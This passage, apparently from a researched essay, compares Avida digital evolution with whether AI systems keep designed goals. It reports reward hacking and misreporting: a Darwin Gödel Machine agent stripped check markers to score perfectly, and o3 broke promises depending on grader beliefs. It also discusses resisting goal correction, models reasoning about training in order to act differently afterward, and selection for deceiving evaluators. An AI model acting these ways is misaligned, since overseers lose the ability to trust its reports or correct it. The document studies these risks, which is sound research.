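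However, error correction only ensures that a program runs as written, and a program that learns will change even when it runs perfectly. *AGI and Lock-In* acknowledges that error correction does not prevent "unpredictable changes that arise from correct processing of data". An AI that acts in the world has to learn new facts and adjust its methods. If its goals are mixed with the rest of its thinking, as human values seem to be, this learning could shift them. A goal can also change if the concepts that define it change in meaning.

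### Resetting systems before they drift

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore suggest giving less power to systems that have learned and acted for a long time. An institution could often reset its AI systems to a state it had tested thoroughly. If a researcher AI needed to think about a problem for a long time, copies that had spent much less time on it would have to approve each new idea. For an important decision, the institution could start many copies of the original system, give each one the arguments in a different order and see whether they agreed.

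Resets help because they stop small changes from accumulating. If a system has a 0.1% chance of drifting each day it runs, the chance that it has drifted after 1,000 days without a reset is 63%. With daily resets, the chance that it has drifted is at most 0.1% on any given day.

The institution could also avoid any argument or technology that tended to change its systems' values. At the extreme, this would mean halting philosophical and technological progress. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman recognise that such measures would also block changes most people would want, such as those that come from learning more about the world. They add that constant resets and tests might seriously wrong the AI systems, if they matter morally.

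The proposal also assumes that the institution already has AI systems that share its goals and is powerful enough to stop others from using rival systems. A company with competitors would find it much harder to keep resetting its systems or to forbid them to learn.

The tests could fail as Ofria's did if a system could tell when it was being tested. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that the tested system would usually be no more competent than its testers, so the testers would notice anything that revealed the test. This reply is reasonable for copies of the same system, but less convincing if each new system is more capable than the one that tests it.

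### An agent that foresees a change to its goals

A self-modifying AI might not need an institution to protect its goals. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, describes an agent that loves books and could acquire the goal of burning them, through a mutation or a malicious agent's suggestion. The agent would judge this change by its present goal and see it as a disaster, so an agent that can foresee such a change will try to prevent it. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, counts keeping one's final goals among the aims useful to agents with almost any final goal.

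If this is right, variation in a self-modifying AI is very different from mutation in Avida. A mutation is as likely to hit the code for EQU as any other code of the same length, whereas an agent with foresight would accept changes that made it more capable and reject those that damaged its goal.

Omohundro allows three exceptions. An agent might have a goal that refers to its own stored goal, such as wanting that stored value to be zero, although few designers would build one. An agent whose goal took up a lot of storage might delete parts it never expected to use, much as digital organisms lose functions under relaxed selection. An agent might also adopt a desire for revenge and tell others about it, because the threat would deter attacks.

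A more common difficulty is that the agent may not be able to check what its successor wants. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) makes a related point about copies, that an agent will usually be more certain of its own commitment to its goals than of theirs. A small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that a redesign would make the agent k times as effective, but that with probability d the successor would have a different goal and be worthless by the agent's standards. An agent that maximises its expected results will go ahead if

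k(1 − d) > 1

| Effectiveness of the successor (k) | Highest risk of losing the goal that the agent would accept |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 9% |
| 1.5 times | 33% |
| 2 times | 50% |
| 10 times | 90% |

An agent that cares only about its goal can therefore still accept redesigns that risk losing that goal. If each redesign made the system 1.1 times as effective but carried a 9% risk of losing the goal, the original goal would have only about a 15% chance of surviving 20 redesigns, even though each one was worthwhile by the agent's own calculation. The agent would be more careful if a changed successor might work against the original goal, or if it could wait for better ways to check whether a redesign preserves the goal.

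The argument also assumes a definite goal. Omohundro accepts that the first systems may have goals that are only implicit in complicated code, but expects them to work out what their goals are before they change themselves. An agent with inconsistent preferences wastes resources. If it prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, it can travel in circles forever. This gives it a reason to make its preferences consistent, but many consistent goals could fit the same inconsistent behaviour, and it may settle on one its designer did not intend. Until it settles on a goal, a system with loosely defined goals may not notice that a change affects them, or may not object.

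Perfect foresight would help an agent preserve the goal it actually has, even if its designer intended a different one. In another of Omohundro's examples, a chess robot keeps count of its wins in a register. If its designer tells it to make that number as large as possible, it can increase the number without playing. The robot would then have a strong reason to resist any correction to its goal.

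### Ellen's argument that no safeguard can last

Remmelt Ellen, building on arguments by Forrest Landry, believes that neither error correction nor foresight could keep AI safe in the long run once it is self-sufficient and can maintain and produce its own hardware without people.

Ellen treats evolution as a physical process that an AI could not replace with a better algorithm. Any part of the system, whether a line of code, a circuit in a neural network or a piece of hardware, becomes more common if its effects help preserve or reproduce it. Learning constantly produces new variants of these parts. To control selection among them, the AI would have to track how each one affected the outside world, but any monitor also consists of many parts with effects of their own.

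Correction also gets harder at higher levels. A computer can detect a damaged packet of data with a checksum, a short code calculated from the contents, but there is no such clear way to define an error in what a neural network has learned. Ellen concludes that some variants would always escape correction, and that those that served the machinery's needs would spread. Manufacturing and running hardware can involve extreme temperatures, toxic chemicals and very little oxygen or water. Ellen therefore thinks self-sufficient AI would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable for people, whatever goals it started with.

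Ellen is right that correcting errors at one level may do little about errors at another, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman largely agree. The weakest step is the move from "a safeguard cannot track every effect" to "selection will defeat it". A safeguard only has to remove harmful variants faster than they spread. This is the persistence condition again, with the safeguard in place of mutation. If a variant has a reproductive advantage s and the safeguard removes a share c of its copies in each generation, the variant spreads only if

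(1 + s)(1 − c) > 1

If the variant has a 10% advantage, removing slightly more than 9% of its copies each generation is enough to eliminate it. The safeguard must be able to detect the variant, but it doesn't need to track all the variant's effects.

The share of variants it removes may fall over time, though. Ellen points out that the variants that escape detection are the ones left to spread. This happened in Ofria's first two tests, but the final version worked.

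One critic suggested using so many safeguards that harm would occur only if they all failed at once. Ellen replied that this works for aircraft software because engineers know what they have to protect and conditions are fairly stable, whereas a learning system keeps changing in ways its original safeguards didn't anticipate. That is a good reason to distrust any fixed set of safeguards, but it doesn't prove that an AI could never update them in time or restrict its own learning. To show that safeguards must fail, Ellen would need to show not only that selection favors harmful variants, but that it is stronger than anything that could oppose it.

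### Evolution on a tree of designs

Even if most AI systems guarded their goals successfully, others might leave more descendants. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) studies competition between lineages of AI systems. It starts from Fisher's fundamental theorem, a classic result in biology. Without mutation, average fitness rises in each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the average. If half a population has a fitness of 1 and half has a fitness of 3, the average is 2 and the variance is 1, so the average rises by 0.5 in the next generation.

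The theorem doesn't hold when offspring differ greatly from their parents. Harris therefore represents all possible AI programs as an endlessly branching tree. Each program designs its successors with fixed probabilities, and a lineage never returns to an earlier design. People control only fitness, which here means how much computing power they give each program's descendants, and not which successors a program proposes.

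In this model, fitness does not have to rise. The simplest tree has a single branch, on which each program designs one successor. If every successor is worse than the program that designed it, fitness falls forever, because selection never has two designs to choose between.

A program's long-run success depends on how fast its whole lineage grows, not on its own fitness. Suppose program A has a fitness of 2 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5. After three generations, A's lineage has grown by a factor of 2 × 1 × 1 = 2 and B's by 1 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, and B's lead keeps growing after that.

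This limits what foresight can achieve. Suppose one lineage checks its successors' goals and grows by 5% per generation, while another skips the checks and grows by 10%. If they start out equal, the first lineage makes up only about 9% of the population after 50 generations. The designed goal can therefore disappear from a population of AI systems even if every system that has it preserves it perfectly.

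Harris then identifies a condition for guaranteeing high fitness, called η-locking. Every program must have at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy of itself, which has the same fitness as the original and only ever produces more locked copies. If there is also an upper limit on the fitness that programs can reach, average fitness converges on that limit. Once a good design has appeared, its locked copies keep multiplying at the same rate, so they outgrow everything less fit, even if the design's other successors are failures.

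A weaker condition, that each program has a fixed chance of producing a successor at least as fit as itself, is not enough, because average fitness can then go up and down indefinitely. Locking also doesn't guarantee a good population if fitness has no upper limit. A new design can then be so successful that its offspring make up almost the whole population, even if a large share of them don't work at all.

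Locking a design protects it from copying errors, as error correction protects data, but selection still determines which designs persist in the population. The designed goal will persist only if it contributes to fitness or happens to accompany a trait that does.

### When deception adds to fitness

Harris applies this result to a case in which people judge the AI systems themselves. A program's fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving its evaluators, and its successors inherit the two parts independently. If there is locking and fitness is limited, evolution pushes both parts to their highest reachable values.

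Suppose capability can add up to 10 to a program's fitness and deception up to 1. The highest possible total is 11, and a program can reach it only with the maximum of both. The fittest possible program is therefore deceptive as long as deception adds some fitness on top of real usefulness, even if it adds less than usefulness does.

This assumes that the two parts don't interfere with each other. If deception took up capacity a program could otherwise use for real work, it would spread only if it added more fitness than the lost work would have. Harris's result is therefore strongest where deceiving an evaluator takes little capacity.

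Harris suggests that people could reduce selection for deception by replacing human judgement with objective measures, such as performance on a well-defined computing task. This could remove the advantage of fooling a person, but Harris notes that programs could still exploit the measure. GenProg, for example, passed a fully automated test with an empty list. This approach would also leave out any goal that nobody knows how to measure automatically, which may include much of what people want from AI.

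Harris also acknowledges that the programs in the model don't communicate, combine their designs or respond to what people do. The model therefore doesn't cover an AI that studies how its evaluators work and designs its successor to get past them, although this is the kind of deliberate redesign that differs most from mutation.

### Selecting beliefs with an imperfect test

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) examines how good a test has to be. Each simulated AI model holds a fixed number of "beliefs". Every belief has a true value, which is how good or bad it is for the world, and an alignment signal, which determines how well it scores on a test. A belief is deceptive if its true value is negative but its signal is positive. Models that score well are more likely to be copied into the next generation, and their true value doesn't directly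 affect their chances.

The correlation between signal and value, ρ, measures the quality of the test. In the simplest version, the expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

Half of all beliefs have a positive signal. If testing removed only the other half, the share of deceptive beliefs would double, as the last column shows.

| Correlation between signal and value | Deceptive beliefs at the start | Share among beliefs with a positive signal |
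|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 33% |
| 0.8 | 10% | 20% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

Eicher found that the deceptive beliefs that spread through the whole population varied from run to run even at a correlation of 0.8, so a good test did not guarantee a good outcome. These runs had no mutation, so the outcome depended heavily on which beliefs the first models happened to hold and on chance afterwards. Selecting more strongly on the same test hardly changed the final share of deceptive beliefs, which was between 19% and 21% at every strength in that set of runs.

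Eicher then drew beliefs from three groups, which were benign, neutral and deceptive on average. When the deceptive group supplied 10% of the beliefs, about 32% of the beliefs in the final population were deceptive. The increase probably exaggerates the effect of selection, because the neutral group's average value was only just above zero and some of its beliefs would also have counted as deceptive from the start.

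Mutation allowed models to swap beliefs for new ones, and selection raised test scores through these swaps. Under the strongest selection, the average score was 0.96 with mutation and 0.70 without it. In the runs with mutation, however, true value was slightly negative under weak selection and fell further as selection became stronger.

Eicher also tried changing the test during the run. Adding questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs did not raise scores significantly and lowered true value. Steadily improving the correlation between signal and value reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered test scores. Combining both changes with mutation worked best, reducing the share of deceptive beliefs by 8.7 points and raising true value, with no significant change in test scores.

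Mutation helped when the test was also improving, because it supplied better beliefs to select. Eicher did not try the changes in pairs, so mutation and a better correlation might have done just as well without the new questions. Eicher also concludes that the combination improved test scores, which contradicts the results. The larger problem in applying this to real AI is that the simulation raised the correlation by assumption. Developers would have to find out their models' true effects before they could improve a test this way.

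### Faster progress towards the wrong target

Lo and Zhao also consider what happens when the evaluator is wrong. Search and learning then move behaviour towards the evaluator's target instead of the true optimum. The agent improves exactly as fast by the evaluator's measure as it would with a correct target, but its true performance settles at a permanently lower level, which it reaches sooner if it generates more variants.

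Selection can still correct the population in this model, because reproduction depends on actual outcomes and a few organisms have the right behaviour from the start. But the correction can be very slow. Suppose the right share of bets on the first state in Lo and Zhao's example is 60% and the evaluator's target is 55%. With one variant per generation, the agent eliminates 99% of its measured shortfall in about six generations. The lineage with the right behaviour then has a growth advantage of only about 0.5% per generation. If that lineage started at one organism in 10,000, it would need roughly 1,800 generations to reach half the population.

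A smaller error by the evaluator does less harm but takes even longer to correct. If the faulty evaluation also determined which systems reproduced, selection would reinforce the error. Selection also could not correct it if no lineage still had the right behaviour.

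## What happens to intended behaviour when AI systems are retrained or rewrite themselves

Since 2025, researchers have tested whether AI systems keep their intended behaviour while they train further, collect memories or rewrite their own code. Most of these systems are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, or agents built on them that use tools and carry out multi-step tasks. To compare these experiments with the Avida runs, we need to know what behaviour the developers intended, what the process rewarded, whether it also tested the intended behaviour, and what changed.

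Developers often want an AI system to refuse harmful requests, while the process that changes it rewards something else, such as working code. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes a common case in which a developer puts an agent in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, where an automatic scorer checks only whether the agent completed the task. Completing the task always earns a reward, even when a person would have wanted the agent to stop. Refusing never earns one, so the reward does nothing to preserve that behaviour.

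### Agents that changed their model, memory, tools or workflow

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied changes to four parts of an agent: its underlying model, its memory of past tasks, its tools, and its workflow (the order in which its steps run and feed into one another). The processes that changed these parts mostly rewarded success at ordinary tasks such as programming, and the researchers measured safety separately.

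| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With an attempted repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Safe responses | Above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory | Refusals of harmful coding requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools the agent made | Unsafe outcomes when it reused them | No comparison | 65.5% | None tested |
| Tools from the internet | Refusals of malicious code, best of six models | No comparison | 7.28% | 69.0% |
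| Workflow | Refusals of harmful coding requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The model in the first row came from Absolute-Zero, a system in which one model alternately invents coding problems and solves them, and trains on the results. Safety fell in every model that trained on data it had generated itself, even when the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Shao and colleagues measured safety every ten steps over 200 steps and found that it declined gradually. A short round of safety training afterwards restored only part of the lost safety. Another agent, which learned to operate a computer by practising on its recent failures, stopped refusing harmful instructions and avoiding phishing websites.

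This resembles decay, because safe behaviour gradually weakened once the process no longer rewarded it. The memory result looks similar but is easier to reverse. An agent worked on real software bugs for three rounds and wrote down strategies from its attempts. When given those notes, it refused far fewer harmful requests. Its underlying model hadn't changed, so deleting the notes would restore the original refusal rate, whereas an Avida organism that has lost EQU has no intact version to go back to.

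Memory could also lead to something closer to subversion. Shao and colleagues gave agents records of past cases in which a particular action had earned good ratings. In more than 60% of test cases, leading models repeated the action in situations where it harmed the user or the business. One medical agent responded to a user who had been shot by offering reassurance and suggesting deep breathing. None of the models acted unsafely without the records. But the test covered only 40 cases, and the researchers wrote the records themselves, so the result shows how models respond to misleading memories but not how often they would form them.

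They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service. The agent behaved safely until, between rounds 50 and 60, it granted an unreasonable refund and got a high rating. Its unsafe responses then rose abruptly. A single well-rated mistake can therefore have an effect that a mutation in Avida would have only after spreading for many generations.

The tool results are weaker evidence of change. In 25 pairs of tasks, agents made a tool for a harmless job and then had a chance to reuse it where security mattered, for example to unpack an archive that might contain a malicious file path. About half the failures came from flaws in the tool and half from careless use of a sound one. Shao and colleagues didn't compare these agents with ones that wrote a new tool for the second job. The agents may have been bad at security from the start, in which case the failures don't show that they lost any intended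 behaviour.

In the workflow experiment, a search program called AFlow tried 20 rounds of changes to a coding agent and kept what worked best on programming problems. The winning design generated three answers, and another step combined them or chose one. That step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request could be the most harmful one.

A rough calculation suggests that this alone could explain the fall in refusals. The original agent refused 36.3% of the time. If the three attempts were independent and the final step never chose a refusal when it had an alternative, the new agent would refuse only when all three attempts did, which is 0.363³ = 4.8% of the time. The observed figure was 5.6%. Attempts at the same request are probably not independent, so the match may be partly luck. Still, the calculation shows how a system can almost lose a designed function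 while every copy of the model in it behaves as before.

Five months later, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), from the same laboratory, reported in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* that newer agents still exploited ratings and reused unsafe tools at "non-negligible levels", and that safety reminders in the prompt gave only superficial protection. The two studies share several researchers, so the second is not an independent replication. More reassuringly, Liu, Yu and colleagues also found that agents that interacted on Moltbook, an online community for AI agents, did not clearly become less safe.

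### Agents that learned from easy problems and from one another

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, ran a more controlled test of whether experience could undo training. They trained two versions of a small model, Qwen3-4B, to use a coding tool on hard mathematics problems. They trained one with DPO, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and the other with GRPO, which generates several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

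The agents then worked on easy problems and kept a record of the results in their prompts. They lost 0.7 points for using the tool and 0.2 for answering directly. A correct answer to an easy problem earned 1.2 points, so an agent that could solve it either way gained a net 0.5 points with the tool and 1.0 without it. Han and colleagues then tested the agents on hard problems.

| Model | Tool use at the start | After five rounds | Accuracy at the start | After five rounds |
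|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |

A correct answer to a hard problem earned 5 points, so using the tool on one was worthwhile if it raised the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. In the GRPO version, tool use fell by 40 percentage points and accuracy by 14. If nothing else affected accuracy, skipping the tool lowered the chance of success by about 35 percentage points, well over the 10 needed to justify using it. The agents therefore became worse even by the environment's own scoring. Using the tool still improved the expected score on hard problems, but the agents had no hard problems to learn this from.

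These figures look more like a gradual decline than the tipping point Han and colleagues describe, and the largest drop in tool use came in the first or second round. Their second experiment fits the description better. After training that discouraged collusion, eight agents repeatedly chose whether to collude. In one version, colluders multiplied their capital by 1.2 if at least four agents colluded and by 0.8 if fewer did. Agents that didn't collude kept what they had, so colluding was worthwhile if it had more than an even chance of success.

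In that version, GRPO training reduced collusion from 76.8% to 35.7%. If every agent colluded with a probability of 35.7%, a colluder would find at least three partners about 48% of the time, which put the group almost exactly at the break-even point. With a threshold of six, a colluder would succeed only about 6% of the time. In the experiments, collusion spread over three rounds when the threshold was two or four, and often fell close to zero when it was six or eight. The training had the same aim in all of these games, and whether the intended behaviour lasted depended on whether agents gained by breaking the rule.

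### An agent that removed the markers for a check

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues introduced in 2025, is closer to a population of digital organisms. It starts with one coding agent and builds an archive of its descendants. In each round it picks a parent, favouring agents that score well and have had few offspring. The parent examines records of its failures and edits its own program. The system then tests the new agent on coding tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. The language model that drives the agents never changes.

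After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems in its test set from SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, compared with 20% for the first agent. On a second test, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Self-editing, the intended function that the process tested directly, persisted.

The agents also sometimes invented the output of tools they had not used, such as the results of tests they had never run. The researchers tried rewarding agents for avoiding this, using a check that relied on special markers in the record of each tool call. One agent got a perfect score without fixing the fault by removing the markers, so the check had nothing to detect.

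This is the same kind of subversion as GenProg's deletion of the file that held the correct answers. In both cases, a program could change something its own score depended on. GenProg's edits were blind, whereas a language model wrote this one after being asked to solve the problem. Foresight about what an edit would do didn't prevent the subversion, and may have made it quicker to find.

### Behaviour that depends on what the grader wants

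Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning to train language models. An automatic grader scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A model could learn the intended task, or it could learn to work out which answers the grader scores highly. The two look the same whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from four stages of one training run, which aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. They then trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. For some copies, the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI leaders who wanted honesty. For others, the documents reversed the two preferences.

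In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could finish the task only by breaking the promise.

| Stage of training | Broke its promise when it believed the grader wanted the task done | Broke its promise when it believed the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which the model could falsify records, gave a similar result. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, across 14 sets of tasks. During training, the model increasingly favoured the grader over users, developers and the law, while its choices among those three changed much less. This makes it less likely that later versions had simply become better at absorbing documents.

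Honesty had become conditional in the late version of o3, like the copying speed of Ofria's organisms, but it had not decayed. The model kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader wanted that. Ofria's organisms responded to one fixed set of numbers, while o3 responded to a general idea of what the grader wanted and could apply it to preferences it had only just learned. Presenting the test differently would not stop such a model from adjusting its behaviour, because it responds to whatever it takes the test to be.

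The experiment covers only one training run, and the increase was weaker on two of the four main sets of coding tasks. The run also left out safety training, so it differs from the full process used to produce a released model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a project for a training course, and Olmo and o3 differ in many ways that could explain the different results. Still, it shows that reinforcement learning with an automatic grader need not produce this dependence.

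### Why training might spread a general strategy

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at several laboratories, examines why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the separate training pressures that change how often a trait appears. One prediction is that, with the same total computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

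Training in more environments favours general strategies over tricks that work in only one. Suppose training consists of 1,000 updates, and each update makes a strategy 0.5% more common relative to the alternatives if the strategy helped. A general strategy that always helps grows by a factor of about 147. If the updates are split evenly between two environments, a trick that works in only one of them is helped by 500 updates and grows by a factor of about 12. With ten environments, it is helped by 100 updates and grows by a factor of about 1.6. The general strategy can therefore overtake the trick by the end of training even if it starts out about 12 times rarer with two environments, or about 89 times rarer with ten.

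*Physics of RL* reports the same pattern in another toy model, where enough variety in training can make up for reward-seeking being very rare at the start. Faster copying is similar in Avida because it helps an organism whatever tasks the experimenter rewards. But following the user's intentions is also a general strategy, so variety favours reward-seeking over it only if the grader sometimes rewards something the user did not want. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* accordingly treats the outcome as far from certain. It mentions inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that an otherwise unwanted behaviour is acceptable, so that a model following instructions can earn as much reward as one seeking reward.

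### Gradient training has no competing copies

Avida's programs compete as separate individuals, whereas gradient training usually changes one model, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. The training algorithm samples some of the model's answers, scores them, and adjusts all the weights slightly to make the better answers more likely. The answers compete in a sense, but they all come from the same weights, and the algorithm combines their scores into a single adjustment before the next step.

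This makes a large difference to rare behaviours. Suppose a behaviour has a share p. In a population of self-copying programs, an advantage s multiplies its odds, p/(1 − p), by 1 + s in every generation, however rare it is. In the simplest kind of gradient training, with two possible answers and a difference in reward of D, the average effect of an update is

change in the logarithm of the odds = a × D × p(1 − p)

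where a is the size of the training step. The factor p(1 − p) is there because the model rarely produces a rare answer, so training rarely gets to reinforce it. The table compares the two processes for a 10% reproductive advantage. It sets the training step so that both take 23 steps to go from 10% to half.

| Starting share of the behaviour | Generations to reach half of a population | Updates to reach half of a model's answers |
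|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23 | 23 |
| 1% | 48 | 188 |
| 0.1% | 72 | About 1,760 |

Methods such as GRPO adjust for the spread of scores within each group of answers, which narrows this difference. They still can't reinforce an answer that never comes up. If a model behaves in a certain way once in a thousand answers, a group of 16 answers has only a 1.6% chance of including it. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the general point that exploration determines which behaviours get evaluated. Mutation in Avida can produce a program unlike any before it, whereas reinforcement learning depends much more on what the model already does.

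*Select and Improve* (2026) supports this with experiments on models trained to reason. Reinforcement learning mostly selected among strategies the models had already learned from earlier training data, and matched different strategies to different problems. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes this pattern as "rich-get-richer". This partly helps a designed goal, because an intended behaviour that is common when reinforcement learning begins starts with an advantage over a rare way of subverting it. In a large Avida population, by contrast, a single better mutant can take over.

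Unrewarded behaviour also decays differently under gradient training than in Avida, where random errors break unrewarded code at a steady rate. Gradient training makes no such errors, so in principle the reward would not change a behaviour that depended on its own weights if those weights had no effect on the rewarded task. Safe behaviour weakened in Absolute-Zero, presumably because the updates that improved its programming also changed weights that safe behaviour relied on.

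In a neural network, shared weights can protect an unrewarded behaviour, as shared instructions protected AND and OR in Ostrowski's populations. But training on one task also alters others through those shared weights. Liu and colleagues found that models became dishonest in unrelated areas when as little as 1–5% of the training data was misaligned.

Developers can also struggle to tell from a model's training which behaviour it has learned. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, put agents through more than 100 sequences of training on one or more tasks, then tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. Conspicuous features of the training environments drove the agents' behaviour in the new ones. An agent could therefore keep scoring well through several rounds of training while pursuing a goal other than the one its developers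 intended.

Finally, when a function starts to disappear from a population in Avida, some organisms still have it, and selection can bring it back if the reward returns. A single model that has lost a behaviour has no unchanged relatives competing with it, and the remedy is for its developers to return to a saved version. Developers do work with a population when they try several ways of training a model and keep the best. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) models training recipes as competing variants with inherited traits. In that comparison, the recipe corresponds to the organism, and the model is what the recipe produces.

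### A model that reasoned about its own training

A digital organism can't influence which of its instructions mutate, but a model in training has some influence over how it changes, because training reinforces what the model does. A model that understood this could choose its actions for their effect on its later self.

In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) found that the model occasionally considers how its actions during training could affect its later behaviour. For example, it considered that a misaligned action might be reinforced, making similar actions more likely. The Apollo researchers had not prompted this reasoning, and the tasks did not mention training. Their best guess is that the habit grew out of elaborate reasoning about graders during reinforcement learning.

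This is a small step towards the goal-protecting agent that Omohundro described. In Højmark and Newman's examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. The same reasoning would work equally well for a model with unwanted goals. It could behave as its developers wished during training, leaving nothing for training to correct, and act differently afterwards.

Ofria's organisms reached a similar result without foresight, whereas the model here could in principle work out the evasion before selection favoured it. Højmark and Newman show only that the reasoning occurs. A model can reason about protecting a goal without succeeding, or even without acting on the thought.

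### Where intended behaviour lasted or improved

Reinforcement learning can also reward the intended behaviour itself. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on realistic situations in areas such as health, science and education, and rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction. These models did better on more than 80% of over 50 alignment tests than models given the same amount of computing power but not this training.

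In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results with open tools on GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller OpenAI model. After 100 training steps, the model was also better at resisting prompts meant to make it play a harmful character. The effect was much weaker on two other models. Samyani and Jozdien suggest that their training data may not have been good enough for those models, or that the models had less room to improve.

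Intended behaviour sometimes lasted even without a continuing reward. In another experiment by Han and colleagues, eight agents bargained over a number for six rounds, some assigned to push it up and the rest to push it down. Agents on the smaller side often got poor feedback for sticking to their role. The untrained model and GPT-4.1-mini abandoned their roles more often as the rounds went on. A version trained with DPO to keep to its role did so consistently, although the feedback during bargaining did not depend on whether it did. Six rounds is a short test, but the untrained model had already begun to abandon its role after the first.

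| Study | Intended behaviour | What earned a reward | Was the intended behaviour tested during the process? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues, model and workflow | Refusing harmful requests | Success at coding | No | Safe behaviour declined |
| Han and colleagues, mathematics | Using a tool on hard problems | Cheap, correct answers to easy problems | No | Tool use declined |
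| Han and colleagues, collusion | Not colluding | Payoff in the game | No | Collusion spread where it was easy and faded where it was hard |
| Han and colleagues, bargaining | Keeping to an assigned role | Moving the number in the proposed direction | No | The DPO-trained model kept to its role |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Not inventing tool output | Score on a check | Yes, but an agent could remove what the check relied on | One agent removed the markers |
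| Højmark and colleagues | Honesty, and following users and developers | The grader's score | No | Behaviour came to depend more on beliefs about the grader |
| vigji | The same | The grader's score | No | No such change |
| Jagadeesh and colleagues | Truthfulness, fairness and similar traits | Those traits | Yes | Most alignment tests improved |

The table fits the persistence condition reasonably well. Intended behaviour improved where training rewarded it directly, and most of the losses occurred where nothing tested it. The proportion of rows showing a loss doesn't indicate how likely a loss is, because most of these researchers were looking for failures and chose situations where the reward differed from the intention.

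The comparison across studies is also weaker than Ostrowski's, where runs differed only in what the environment rewarded. A closer experiment would train copies of one model on the same coding problems, reward half of the copies for refusing harmful requests, and measure the safety of all copies at regular intervals. Varying the share of harmful requests would show how much reward the behaviour needs to last.

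### Whether a closed system can stay safe

*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) makes the much stronger claim that a society of AI agents cannot continuously evolve itself in complete isolation from people and stay as safe as it was. The basic reasoning is that agents that learn only from one another receive no new information about what people want. Each round of learning may lose or distort some of the information they already had, and nothing inside the system can replace it.

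Absolute-Zero's gradual decline is consistent with this, since it trained on problems it wrote itself. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) let a small model choose its own reward. After each answer, the model scored itself from 0 to 9 with no criteria, and training used that score. Zhong ran this 60 times from the same starting model, with the same prompts in the same order, and all 60 runs ended up somewhat different. The original model always said that it was Qwen3.5 and had no feelings. One of its successors called itself the Guardian Angel of China, and others claimed to be suffering.

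These runs look like drift in a very small population, except that the model's scores reinforced some answers over others. Small random differences in sampling changed the model, which then scored its next answers differently, and the differences grew. This is a toy experiment on a model with about two billion weights, and Zhong describes it that way.

Neither result shows that the three conditions are incompatible. A closed system can't gain information about human values, but it doesn't have to lose what it started with. It could keep a read-only copy of the original model, protect it with error correction, and let that copy veto any change that makes the rest of the system less safe. Such a system would be isolated, could keep evolving, and would stay safe as long as the original model's judgement was good enough. The impossibility claim holds only if every part has to evolve, including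 the part that checks the others.

The argument is strongest on the condition about judgement. As the system gained new abilities, it would meet situations that the original model had never seen and might judge badly, and isolation would prevent anyone from updating that model. Data from Moltbook can't settle how soon this would happen, because the agents there are not cut off from people. A better test would be to run Absolute-Zero's kind of self-training twice, once as before and once with a frozen copy of the starting model screening each update, and see whether safety still declined in the second case.

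## Whether people still control which AI systems reproduce

In the digital evolution experiments, functions lasted when they helped organisms reproduce, and the experimenter often decided what helped. Whether a designed goal lasts in AI therefore depends on who or what decides which systems get copied. Researchers debated this in 2026 in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences.

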